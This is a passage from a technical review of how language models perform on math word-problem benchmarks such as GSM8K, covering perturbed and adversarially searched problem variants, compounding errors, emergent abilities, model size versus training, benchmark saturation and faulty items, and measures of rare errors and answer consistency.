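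These tests measure how well models handle altered wording, but they are a poor check for contamination. A model that had memorised the answer to an original problem could still get six of the seven kinds of altered item right, because those six keep the same answer. The study is also small for a comparison of model sizes. It covers four models from three companies, and the size of only one is known.

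### Searching for the versions a model gets wrong

Random changes can miss the versions of a problem that are hardest for a given model. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) searched for those versions with a method they call logic-preserving difficulty scaling, which keeps the logic of each Apple template and varies only the names and numbers.

The search needs a way to estimate how hard each version is. The researchers first collected 200 correct answers to other versions of the same template and recorded the values inside the model as it wrote them. A new answer is probably wrong if its values are far from these. For Llama 3.1 8B, a wrong answer's values were farther away than a right one's about 80% of the time.

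The search then works in rounds:

1. Start with one version of the problem and change one name or number at a time to make many new versions.
2. Pick 16 of these for testing, mostly those that a quicker estimate marks as difficult, plus some at random.
3. Have the model answer them and measure how far each answer is from the correct ones.
4. Keep the 16 versions with the greatest distances and repeat, for 15 rounds in total.

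After six rounds, Llama 3.1 8B typically failed every version that the search had kept. Across all the versions the search tried, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy was 17.6% lower than on the original GSM8K problems, compared with 9.7% lower on random versions. Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy was 9.0% lower on the search's versions and 2.2% lower on random ones. Random testing therefore made Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 72B look more reliable than they were.

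Size did not determine which models held up best. Llama 3.1 70B lost only 2.3% in the search, much less than Qwen2.5 72B, which is about the same size. But even Llama 3.1 70B solved only 42% of the hardest 5% of versions, compared with 11% for the 8B Llama.

These figures are deliberately unfavourable because the search looks for each model's failures, so they are a poor guide to how often a user would get a wrong answer to an ordinary problem. But they show that a model can solve a problem and fail another version with the same logic, which is a failure of reliability whatever its average score.

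Training can reduce this weakness. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on difficult versions it had got wrong raised its accuracy on templates outside the training set from 69.3% to 83.0%. Training on easier versions raised it only to 72.9%.

### Does the gap between small and large models widen?

New and altered problems usually widen the gap between larger and smaller models, by an amount that depends on what changes. On Apple's original 100 problems, Gemma 2 27B led the 9B version by 5 points, Phi-3 medium led Phi-3 mini by 4, and GPT-4o scored the same as GPT-4o mini. With new names and numbers, the gaps were 9, 2 and 3 points, differences from the original small enough to be due to chance. With two added clauses, the gaps grew to 22, 16 and 16 points.

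The added clauses probably widened the gaps because they made the problems harder. Two models can both score around 90% on an easy test even if one is much better at longer problems. Contamination is a separate effect, which inflates a small model's score on the easy test itself.

The evidence for that second effect is weaker. In the re-test by Długosz and colleagues, the 18 models of up to 9B parameters lost an average of 5.6 points on altered problems, while the 14B and 27B models lost 2.8 and 2.4 points. Two larger models are too few to establish a trend. The GSM1k results fit the same pattern, since the largest drops were among smaller open models and the strongest models' scores hardly dropped.

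The gap between large and small models narrows when a test is so hard that both usually fail. Gemma 2 27B led the 2B version by 46 points on the original problems but by only 14 when the problems included an irrelevant detail, because both models failed most of the time. In Golsefid's tests, the gap between o4-mini and Phi-4-mini grew from 26 points to 52 when the problems were misspelt, but on unanswerable questions the small model scored 7 points higher.

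A high GSM8K score is therefore more likely to overstate the ability of a small model than of a large one, especially if the small model comes from a family that did worse on new problems. Most of these results come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Newer small models have higher scores, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to new problems until they are tested on some.

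## Why do larger models score higher?

Within a family of models, the larger ones usually score higher because they misunderstand fewer problems and make fewer mistakes per step. Making fewer mistakes per step matters more when a problem has more steps. Better training can also reduce both kinds of error in a small model, so size is only one of the causes.

### How errors add up over several steps

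If a model gets each step of a problem right with probability p, it gets n steps in a row right with probability p^n. At 99% per step, a model solves 92% of eight-step problems, and at 95% it solves 66%. A gap of 4 points per step has become a gap of 26 points per problem. This table shows the percentage of problems solved at four levels of accuracy per step:

| Accuracy per step (%) | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 50 steps |
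|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 43.0 | 0.5 |
| 95 | 90.3 | 81.5 | 66.3 | 7.7 |
| 99 | 98.0 | 96.1 | 92.3 | 60.5 |
| 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 95.1 |

If a model gets each step right independently with probability p, its chance of solving the whole problem falls to 50% at ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. That is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues from this formula that progress can look slow on short problems while it is fast on long ones. Going from 99% to 99.9% per step adds less than two percentage points on two-step problems, but the model can work through ten times as many steps before its chance of success falls to 50%.

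The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success whatever happened before it, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Neither is quite true of word problems. Errors tend to cluster in hard problems. In the extreme case, a model gets every step right in 95% of problems and every step wrong in the rest. Its accuracy per step is 95%, but it solves 95% of problems however long they are.

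The 2022 results allow a rough check of the formula. With a chain of thought, PaLM 540B solved 94.1% of the one-step problems that Wei and colleagues gave it. From that, the formula predicts 88.5% on MultiArith, where most problems take two steps, but the model scored 94.7%. PaLM 8B solved 46.6% of the one-step problems, so the formula predicts 21.7% on MultiArith, but the model scored 15.8%. The two sets of problems differ in more than length, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the formula is only a first approximation.

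### Keeping a running total

Sinha's team tested the assumptions with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the researchers name one word. The model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and writes only the new total.

The tests covered four Qwen3 models from 4B to 32B and three Gemma 3 models from 4B to 27B. All except the two 4B models almost always got the first turn right, although that turn is easier than the rest because the total starts at zero. The larger models then kept the total correct for many more turns than the smaller ones. Even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns, while a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to fall below 50%.

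Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, so the first assumption was wrong here. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns before asking for the next total. When they corrected every earlier answer, models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but this loss shrank with size and almost disappeared in models above 200 billion parameters. When they inserted mistakes instead, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and it kept falling as they inserted more. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, where a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own. It also happened in larger models.

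Self-conditioning matters less for a word problem than for longer work. One wrong step usually makes the answer to a word problem wrong, so any mistakes after it don't lower the score. But if a model is filling in a spreadsheet row by row, an early mistake could make the later rows less accurate too.

Turning on the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models removed the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because the models' reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

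In another version, the model had to add up many words in a single turn. Without written working, no model managed more than six words with 80% accuracy, including Kimi K2, which has about 1,000B parameters. Among reasoning models, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

These models are from 2025, but the comparison shows how much a short test can understate the difference between models. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would have been right on 99.99% of steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 99.81%. At those rates, they would score 99.9% and 98.5% on eight-step problems. That 1.4-point gap would correspond to an eighteenfold difference in the length of task each model could handle.

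It is less clear why larger models stay accurate over more steps when smaller models can already do each step. One idea is that large models contain several internal routes to the same result, and the errors of these routes average out. Sinha's team tried to imitate this by taking a majority vote over many answers from one model, but this did not improve results as much as using a larger model did.

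### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Chain-of-thought prompting is one of many abilities that researchers have called emergent because they seemed to appear suddenly in large models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists 137 such abilities. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), gives the example of three-digit addition. A 6B model got 1% of the sums right, a 13B model 8% and a 175B model 80%.

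In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that all-or-nothing marking creates such jumps. They start from a model's loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the correct next token. Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, and they assume for illustration that it follows a power of the number of parameters, N:

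loss = (N / c)^α

Here c is a constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is e^(−loss). If errors are independent, the probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right is e^(−L × loss). This is the compounding formula again, with tokens in place of steps. While the loss is high, the model almost never gets a long answer completely right, so accuracy stays near zero. Accuracy then climbs steeply, even though the loss falls at a steady pace.

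The addition example fits this explanation fairly well. Fitted to only the 6B and 13B results, the formula predicts that the 175B model will score about 72%, and it actually scored 80%. But three rounded figures are weak evidence. The prediction would be 81% if the 6B model's unrounded score were 0.5%, and 63% if it were 1.5%.

Schaeffer's team tested the explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy rose sharply with model size when the answers had four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct, the scores rose smoothly with size. A larger set of questions also showed that the small models, which had seemed to fail completely, got a few answers right.

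Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at abilities that others had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. More than 92% of these abilities had appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. They acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent, but their simple model still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 for 4237 + 5487, only one token needs changing, but the answer is 7,000 below the correct sum of 9724. They also point out that scores on a few tasks, including modular arithmetic, had jumped even with partial credit.

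Later studies found abrupt changes on smooth measures too, mostly by following models through training. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at many points in training on two multiple-choice exams, measuring both accuracy and the probability each model gave to the correct option. Both measures began to improve when the training loss fell below a certain level.

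*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting values. On tasks such as addition, the models of a given size split into a group that had learned the skill and a group that had not, and the split remained under a continuous measure. According to Berti and colleagues, the share of successful models rose smoothly with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a gradual rise by chance.

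Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause. They studied ten training runs of Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters. One task was to continue a sequence of digits that had already appeared once. The probability of the correct digit stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model.

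The rise coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the parts that select which earlier tokens to use. Some heads had learned to attend to the previous token and others to the matching place in the earlier sequence. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before the rise, that version could also do most of the task. All ten runs at 160M and 410M learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

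These findings are compatible with much of what Schaeffer's team argued. A model can learn one skill abruptly even though average accuracy on a test that needs many skills rises gradually with model size. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sun and Wang that is consistent with this. It covered 1,186 models on six tests, including GSM8K, and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp jump on any of the twelve.

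The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Researchers have not settled which jumps reflect a real change inside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they also disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

For numerical problems, all-or-nothing marking is still more useful, because someone who needs a total gains little from having four of its five digits right. The smooth measures are better for predicting when a larger model will become accurate enough to use.

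### Which mistakes did larger models stop making?

Accuracy alone doesn't show what kind of mistake a model makes, so Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong answers that LaMDA 137B gave to GSM8K problems. They sorted them by what it would take to correct the working:

| What was wrong | Answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the arithmetic | 4 | 3 bushes with 25 roses each and 8 thorns per rose, worked out as 300 thorns instead of 600 |
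| Only a number in the wrong place | 8 | 15 hours a week for 50 weeks, written as 15 × 30 |
| One missing step | 11 | Finds that a second recipe has 40 instructions, but doesn't add the 20 in the first |
| Misunderstood problem or incoherent working | 27 | 110 coins with 30 more gold than silver, answered as 30 gold coins instead of 70 |

Another 17 answers contained arithmetic errors alongside other mistakes, so they would still have been wrong with the arithmetic corrected. In a separate test, the researchers had a program recalculate every equation a model wrote and carry the results forward. This raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K only from 56.9% to 58.6%. The other four models gained between 2.3 and 3.5 points.

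On easier problems, a calculator helped weaker models much more. UL2 20B went from 19.1% to 42.7% on the MAWPS word problems, and LaMDA 137B from 57.9% to 69.3%, while PaLM 540B gained 0.2 points. Weak models could often plan a simple solution but got the arithmetic wrong. On the harder GSM8K problems, their plans were usually wrong too, so fixing the arithmetic seldom produced a correct answer.

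The calculator test concerns the mistakes a model still makes after writing out its steps, and most of those come from misreading the problem or leaving something out. This is compatible with the finding by Sprague's team that writing out the steps helps mainly with carrying out calculations, because that finding is about what a model gains from writing them out.

To see what extra size changed, Wei's team read 45 wrong answers from PaLM 62B and checked whether PaLM 540B solved the same problems. They classified 20 of the errors as misunderstandings, 18 as missing steps and 7 as other errors. The larger model fixed a substantial part of each group.

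In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. The 62B model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24 pieces. The 540B model converted the wire's length to 48 inches and correctly answered 8. In another problem, each of four schools sends two basketball teams of five players, with a coach for each team. The 62B model counted 40 players but only 4 coaches. The 540B model correctly counted 8 coaches, for a total of 48 people.

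The comparison overstates the effect of size because it covers only problems that the smaller model missed. An equally good model would also have solved some of them. For example, when given a different prompt, Llama 3.1 8B solved about half of the problems it had missed. A fair comparison would also count the problems that only the smaller model solved.

### What newer comparisons found

*Where Larger Models Excel* (Lin and Huang, 2026) compared two pairs of reasoning models on hard questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. Qwen3 32B averaged 65.8%, while Qwen3 8B averaged 59.4%. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models scored 66.9% at 120B and 59.5% at 20B.

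The researchers asked every question ten times and kept those that the larger model solved at least six more times than the smaller one. This left 115 questions for Qwen3 and 106 for GPT-OSS. Gemini 3 Pro then read pairs of solutions, one correct and one incorrect, and listed what the larger model had done better. A program grouped similar items from these lists.

Most of the common groups involved using the conditions of a problem. The larger models more often restated the conditions in a usable form, ruled out answers that broke them, and checked intermediate results against them. The smaller models relied more on trial and error. They usually made their first mistake when turning the problem into mathematics or carrying out the solution, and seldom when reading the question. When a small model attempted the same question more than once, it also tended to go wrong at the same stage, which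 suggests a lasting weakness more than chance.

However, the method could only find advantages of the larger model. Lin and Huang selected questions on which it did better, told Gemini which solution was correct and asked for reasons. They also didn't count how often each habit appeared on questions that both models solved. Their description is plausible and agrees with what Wei's team saw in 2022, but it doesn't show that these habits caused the difference in scores.

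Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, counted mistakes more directly. They gave three puzzle tasks to Qwen3 models of 1.7B, 8B and 32B with their reasoning modes on. A language model labelled each step of the reasoning, and a program kept track of what the Qwen3 model had established so far. It could then check, for example, whether a new result followed from the earlier ones. The size comparison used the same 80 to 88 problems per task for all three models and measured how often each type of failure occurred per 100 steps:

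| Type of failure | 1.7B to 8B | 8B to 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving a result that the earlier ones don't allow | fell | no clear change |
| Wrongly rejecting an idea that could still work | fell | no clear change |
| Building on an idea it had already rejected | fell | fell |
| Deriving or checking the same result again | fell | no clear change |
| Giving a final answer that contradicts its own results | no clear change | no clear change |
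| Reaching the wrong verdict when checking a result | no clear change | no clear change |
| Abandoning an idea that could still work | no clear change | no clear change |
| Returning to a subgoal without making progress | no clear change | no clear change |
| Dropping a subgoal that was still achievable | rose | no clear change |
| Searching further after finding a correct solution | no clear change | no clear change |

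The 8B model derived unsupported results about 36% less often per step than the 1.7B model, and wrongly rejected ideas roughly half as often. The 32B model showed no noticeable further reduction in either error. The most harmful failure was giving a final answer that contradicted the model's own results. The odds of a wrong answer were about ten times as high in 8B attempts with this failure as in other attempts of the same length on the same task. The estimated rate of this failure fell with model size, but the drop could be due to chance. Testing more problems might reveal a slow decline.

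In the study, Qwen3 8B often checked its work but caught fewer than a third of its unsupported results. The compounding formula assumes that models never correct themselves, so it is too pessimistic, though by less than the amount of checking might suggest.

Size improved accuracy more on some tasks than on others. On plans for moving objects such as blocks, the three models scored 2.6%, 25.6% and 57.1%. On logic puzzles they scored 49.0%, 70.2% and 75.4%, and nearly all the failures of the two larger models were attempts that reached the token limit. The 24 Game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, is the closest of the three tasks to a numerical problem. The models scored 80.8%, 78.0% and 78.8% on it, so the larger models did no better. In most failures on that game, the model didn't use the four numbers as required, gave an unreadable answer, or ran out of tokens before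 answering.

The planning score more than doubled between the 8B and 32B models, but the overall rate of almost every type of failure stayed about the same. Li and colleagues therefore seem to have missed part of what makes the largest model better, or pooling the three tasks may have hidden it. They also tested only puzzles and a single family of models, so the results might differ for word problems.

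### Size or training?

Larger models learn more from the same training text, but a smaller model can make up for this with more or better training. According to a survey by Berti and colleagues, the 2024 study of training loss compared models of 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters and found that those with the same loss often scored about the same, whatever their size. This suggests that size helps mainly because a larger model reaches a lower loss. But the survey also mentions two models with matching loss and very different abilities.

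Distillation, the training of one model on another's output, is a common way to improve small models. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, used it to separate the effect of size from the effect of learning to reason. A 235B Qwen3 model answered the same 1.3 million prompts with its reasoning mode on and with it off. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on one set of answers or the other. These are their average scores on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME:

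| Size | Trained on ordinary answers (%) | Trained on reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 |
| 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 |
| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 |

The 3B model trained on reasoning scored higher than the 14B model trained on ordinary answers, so training made up for a nearly fivefold difference in size. Size still mattered among models with the same training, since the 14B model scored far above the 0.5B model in both columns. The model that supplied the answers scored 92.1%, well above every model trained on them.

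Very small models may not be able to use long reasoning. When the training data was 300,000 mathematics problems instead of the general prompts, learning from reasoning raised the 14B model's score from 66.3% to 81.3% but lowered the 0.5B model's from 14.5% to 9.2%. Across all sizes, wrong answers were one and a half to two times as long as right ones. The smaller models often followed dead ends or restated the problem without making progress.

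Reasoning also takes more computation, in both training and use, because the reasoning texts were 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary answers. A 7B model trained on ordinary answers did about as well on these mathematics tests as a 1.5B model trained on reasoning, and training the 7B model took less computation. Boizard and colleagues found that for a fixed amount of computation, a larger model with ordinary training was usually the better choice. The exceptions were tasks without multiple-choice options, which include most numerical problems. On these tasks, reasoning was worth the extra computation for models of about 7B and larger. Models trained on ordinary answers first and reasoning afterwards got most of the benefit when reasoning made up only a quarter of the data.

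Recent 8B models solve far more of GSM8K than PaLM 540B did in 2022, so better training since then has outweighed a very large difference in size. On a test this easy, extra size can raise the score only slightly. It can raise it more on harder tasks, as the planning scores of the three Qwen3 models show.

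## When scores level off near the top, how reliable are the models?

Scores on a test usually rise for a few years and then level off. On GSM8K, the best models now score 98% or more, so a much better model could gain only a point or two. Scores can level off because faulty questions lower even a perfect model's score, because the test is too easy or too short to separate strong models, or because the models still make real mistakes. Only real mistakes are a failure of reliability, but a published score doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

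Developers tend to drop a test once scores level off near the top and move on to a harder one. Vendrow and colleagues argue that nobody then has a reason to work on the last few errors. Those errors matter most to someone who needs every calculation to be right.

### When a test no longer separates the best models

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-only tests, including GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2025. They call a test saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest the test seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but score far below that limit, the test has only stagnated, and scores may spread out again with a new kind of model.

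To measure this, they take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divide it by the standard error of that gap:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the gap

saturation index = e^(−R²)

An index near 1 means the top five models are too close to tell apart. On MATH-500, the top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The researchers estimated the standard error of this one-point gap at 3.4 points, so R was 0.30 and the index was 0.92. Of the 60 tests, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study counts as high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

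The count of 29 depends heavily on the researchers' decision to use the square root of the number of questions when calculating standard errors, which they did to stop the largest tests from dominating the results. This treats MATH-500 as if it had only 22 questions. With all 500, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index 0.14, which the study would class as low saturation, although the top five would still be too close to separate with confidence. When the researchers tried the full number of questions, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same category out of five, but the ranking of the tests changed little.

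The index also doesn't measure how close the scores are to the maximum. LiveBench, a test whose questions change regularly, had an index of 0.99 although its top models scored only about 79%. Scores on some of the 29 tests may therefore have leveled off before models came close to solving them.

Of the tests less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly because the formula includes the standard error. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 tests had private questions.

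Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be good news. If a test is sound, saturation may mean that models have mastered the task. But it may also mean that the test is too coarse to show their remaining weaknesses. Someone has to examine the wrong answers one by one to tell which is the case.

### Checking 300 GSM8K problems by hand

Vendrow's team checked 15 older tests for faulty problems, including a sample of 300 problems from GSM8K. They gave every problem to several leading models and inspected the problems that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 GSM8K problems as badly written and corrected the stored answer to one more, so 9% of the sample was faulty.

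One of the removed problems contradicts itself. It starts with ten stalls of cows and later divides new cows among "the twenty stalls". In another, two people catch starfish, sea horses and clownfish, and the question is how many fish they caught. The stored answer, 32, wrongly counts starfish as fish.

The team then compared the errors of 24 model versions before and after the cleaning. The average fell from 10.1 errors on the original 300 problems to 5.2 on the 274 that remained, so about half of the apparent mistakes came from flaws in the test. Among the other tests, the proportion was 77% on SVAMP, a collection of simpler word problems, but only 5% on the high-school mathematics questions from MMLU.

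These are the numbers of errors on the 274 clean GSM8K problems for five pairs of models:

| Family | Smaller or cheaper model | Errors | Larger model | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 70B | 7 | 405B | 2 |
| Mistral | Small | 19 | Large | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | Haiku | 10 | Sonnet (October) | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Flash | 11 | Pro | 6 |
| GPT-4o | mini | 6 | GPT-4o (August) | 4 |

The larger model made fewer errors in every pair, but some of the differences are weak evidence that it is more reliable. The November version of GPT-4o made 7 errors, one more than GPT-4o mini. The Llama gap could also be luck. Even if the 70B model missed both of the problems that the 405B model missed, the two would differ on only five problems, and if they were equally good, the same model would get all five right one time in 16. The Mistral gap is too large to explain this way.

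No model solved all 274 problems. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini came closest, with one error each. So the plateau on GSM8K in January 2025 came partly from flawed problems and partly from real model errors.

The faulty items also cast doubt on the highest scores on the original test. The average model lost only about five marks on the 27 faulty items in the sample, so models gave the stored answer to most of them. If 9% of the full test is also faulty, it has about 119 such items, and a model that missed them as often as these models did would lose about 21 marks. ERNIE 5.0's score of 99.7% allows only four errors in total. A newer model may be better at guessing what the writer of an unclear question meant, but a model that had seen the stored answers in training would get the same score.

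The cleaned set is not perfect either. The team inspected only problems that some model had missed, so a faulty item would remain if every model gave the stored answer. At least one problem they kept is debatable. A company pays employees 600 dollars a month and, once they have stayed for five years, raises their pay every year by 10% of the starting salary. Sylvie has just completed five years, and the question is what her annual salary will be after three more. Three rises make it 9,360 dollars. Six of the ten models listed as failing answered 10,080 dollars, which includes a fourth rise at the five-year mark and is a reasonable reading.

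### The mistakes that were left

Other errors were unmistakable. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't show up. She has invited 16 friends and the bags cost $2 each, so she will spend $24. Ten models, including Llama 3.1 405B and one version of GPT-4o, answered 18, which is the result of allowing for the missing guests twice.

By reading such errors, the team found that one model, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, repeatedly rounded up answers that were already whole numbers. In one problem, a school with 67 classrooms of 66 students each needs buses that seat 6. The model correctly calculated 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737, then wrote that a fraction of a bus is impossible and answered 738. In a problem about bags of dog food, it rounded exactly 5 up to 6.

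Both correct answers have few divisors, since 5 is prime and 737 is 11 × 67. To test whether this mattered, the researchers generated more problems that needed a single exact division, with answers between 3 and 300. They discarded cases where the model got the division itself wrong. The model rounded up incorrectly 20% of the time when the answer was prime, and less often when the answer had more divisors.

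A model can therefore score 98% on clean problems and still fail one time in five on a narrow group of them. An ordinary test would barely show this, because few of its items belong to that group. A company that used the model to book buses would run into these failures repeatedly.

These models are now nearly two years old, and results for newer ones usually come from the original GSM8K items. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) includes scores on 50 of those items. Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved all 50, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 48 with its reasoning mode on, and Kimi k2.5 solved 46, the same number as the much older Qwen2.5 7B.

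### What does a run without errors prove?

A perfect score on 50 problems is compatible with a fairly high error rate. If a model gets each problem wrong with probability e, independently of the others, it gets n problems in a row right with probability (1 − e)^n. The largest plausible error rate is the one at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − e)^n = 0.05

For small e, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

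| Problems solved without an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 274 (the cleaned GSM8K sample) | 1.1% |
| 500 (MATH-500) | 0.6% |
| 1,319 (the whole GSM8K test) | 0.23% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

A model that solved all 274 clean problems could still make about 11 mistakes in every 1,000 problems. DeepSeek-R1 made one mistake on the 274, so its error rate could be as high as about 17 in every 1,000. To show that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000, a model would have to solve about 3,000 problems without an error, more than twice as many as the GSM8K test contains.

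Some of the other cleaned tests are even shorter. One has only 100 problems, and a model with a true error rate of 1% would get all of them right 37% of the time. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that sets this small are not enough to reliably distinguish an error rate of 1% from zero. Combining tests helps a little. OpenAI's o1 at its "high" setting made no errors on the four simplest mathematics tests, which together have 694 problems. Its error rate on problems of that kind was therefore probably below 0.43%.

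The rule assumes that the test problems are a random sample of the problems that users will ask. If users' problems are longer, or contain different numbers, the limit doesn't apply to them. The rule also assumes that the stored answers are correct, since a wrong one would count as an error against a model that never made a mistake.

### Rare errors that keep coming back

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, measured error rates far below what GSM8K can detect. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. The team changed the names and numbers in nine of Apple's GSM8K templates to produce about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three fairly small models and counted an answer as wrong only if the majority vote over several attempts was wrong.

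On one template, about remora fish, the error rates with 16 votes were 0.025% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math 7B. All three models were more than 99.9% accurate, and a test of 1,319 problems would have shown no difference between them. But over a million such problems, the Qwen model would make about 610 mistakes and gpt-oss-20b about 250.

The errors clustered on particular numbers. In a template about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. In one of these, it correctly found 84 golf balls, then calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In another template, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's errors came from versions in which an area was 35, and it repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. In a problem that gave a ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water, Qwen2.5-Math 7B tended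 to convert cups into teaspoons, which the problem did not call for, when the ratio contained a single cup.

Majority voting removes mistakes that a model makes only occasionally, but it can't remove a mistake that the model makes almost every time a certain number appears. A user whose work involves that number would find the model unreliable even if its average error rate were tiny.

Clustering also makes rare errors cheaper to measure. The team's method searches for the numbers that cause trouble:

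1. Draw versions of a problem at random and see which ones the model gets wrong.
2. Make the names and numbers in those versions more likely to come up in the next draw.
3. Repeat this for ten rounds.
4. Estimate the overall error rate, dividing the weight of each failure by how much the search had favoured that version.

The last step corrects for the search, so the result estimates the error rate on randomly chosen versions, unlike the figures from Mondorf and colleagues' search. For most combinations of model and template, random testing needed 1 to 17 times as many problems as this method for the same precision, and in the method's best case it needed 156 times as many.

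For some combinations the model made no errors in a million draws, and the team put the upper limit on the error rate at 0.00053%. This is higher than the rule of three would give because they used a stricter confidence level of 99%. The limit is less certain than it looks because the draws reused stored answers to about 100,000 versions. It also applies to only one template at a time, and error rates can differ widely between templates. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's was 0.033% on the remora problem but 2.59% on another template.

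### Right on average or right every time?

As with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's nine wrong AIME answers, an average doesn't show whether a model keeps failing the same problems. Repeated runs do. Suppose that two models both average 90%. Model A always solves the same nine problems in ten and always fails the tenth. Model B has a 90% chance of solving any problem each time. Over five runs, their results look very different:

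| Measure | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90 | 90 |
| Problems solved in all five runs | 90 | 59 |
| Problems solved by a majority of the five answers | 90 | 99.1 |
| Problems solved at least once | 90 | 99.999 |

The 59% is 0.9^5. Users who ask each question once face the same 10% risk of error with either model. Model B is better for users who can ask five times, because taking the majority answer corrects nearly all of its errors, while asking Model A again never helps. Model A is better if users can learn which problems it fails and avoid giving it those.

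Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, proposed a measure of this called G-Pass@k. The tester collects n answers to a question, of which c are correct, and calculates the chance that k answers drawn from them are all correct:

G-Pass@k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. A model's score is the average over all questions. Liu's team used 48 answers per question and k = 16. The measure is strict: if 47 of the 48 answers are right, the question scores only 67%, because a third of the possible draws of 16 include the wrong answer. A looser version accepts a draw if, for example, three quarters of its answers are correct.

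### Are larger models more consistent?

Liu and colleagues tested models on LiveMathBench, their own collection of exam and competition problems in English and Chinese. The table compares accuracy with one greedy answer and the strict measure over 16 answers:

| Model | One answer (%) | All 16 correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.0 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.8 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.0 | 16.0 |
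| Qwen2.5 32B | 50.8 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.7 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 44.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 57.6 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.1 | 69.5 |

The researchers concluded from the nearly identical results of the 32B and 72B Qwen models that greater size may not make a model much more consistent. Their comparisons with smaller models show larger gains in consistency. Llama 3.1 70B was only 6 points ahead of the 8B version on a single answer, but it was almost three times as likely to get all 16 right. Qwen2.5 32B also kept more of its single-answer score than the 7B version did.

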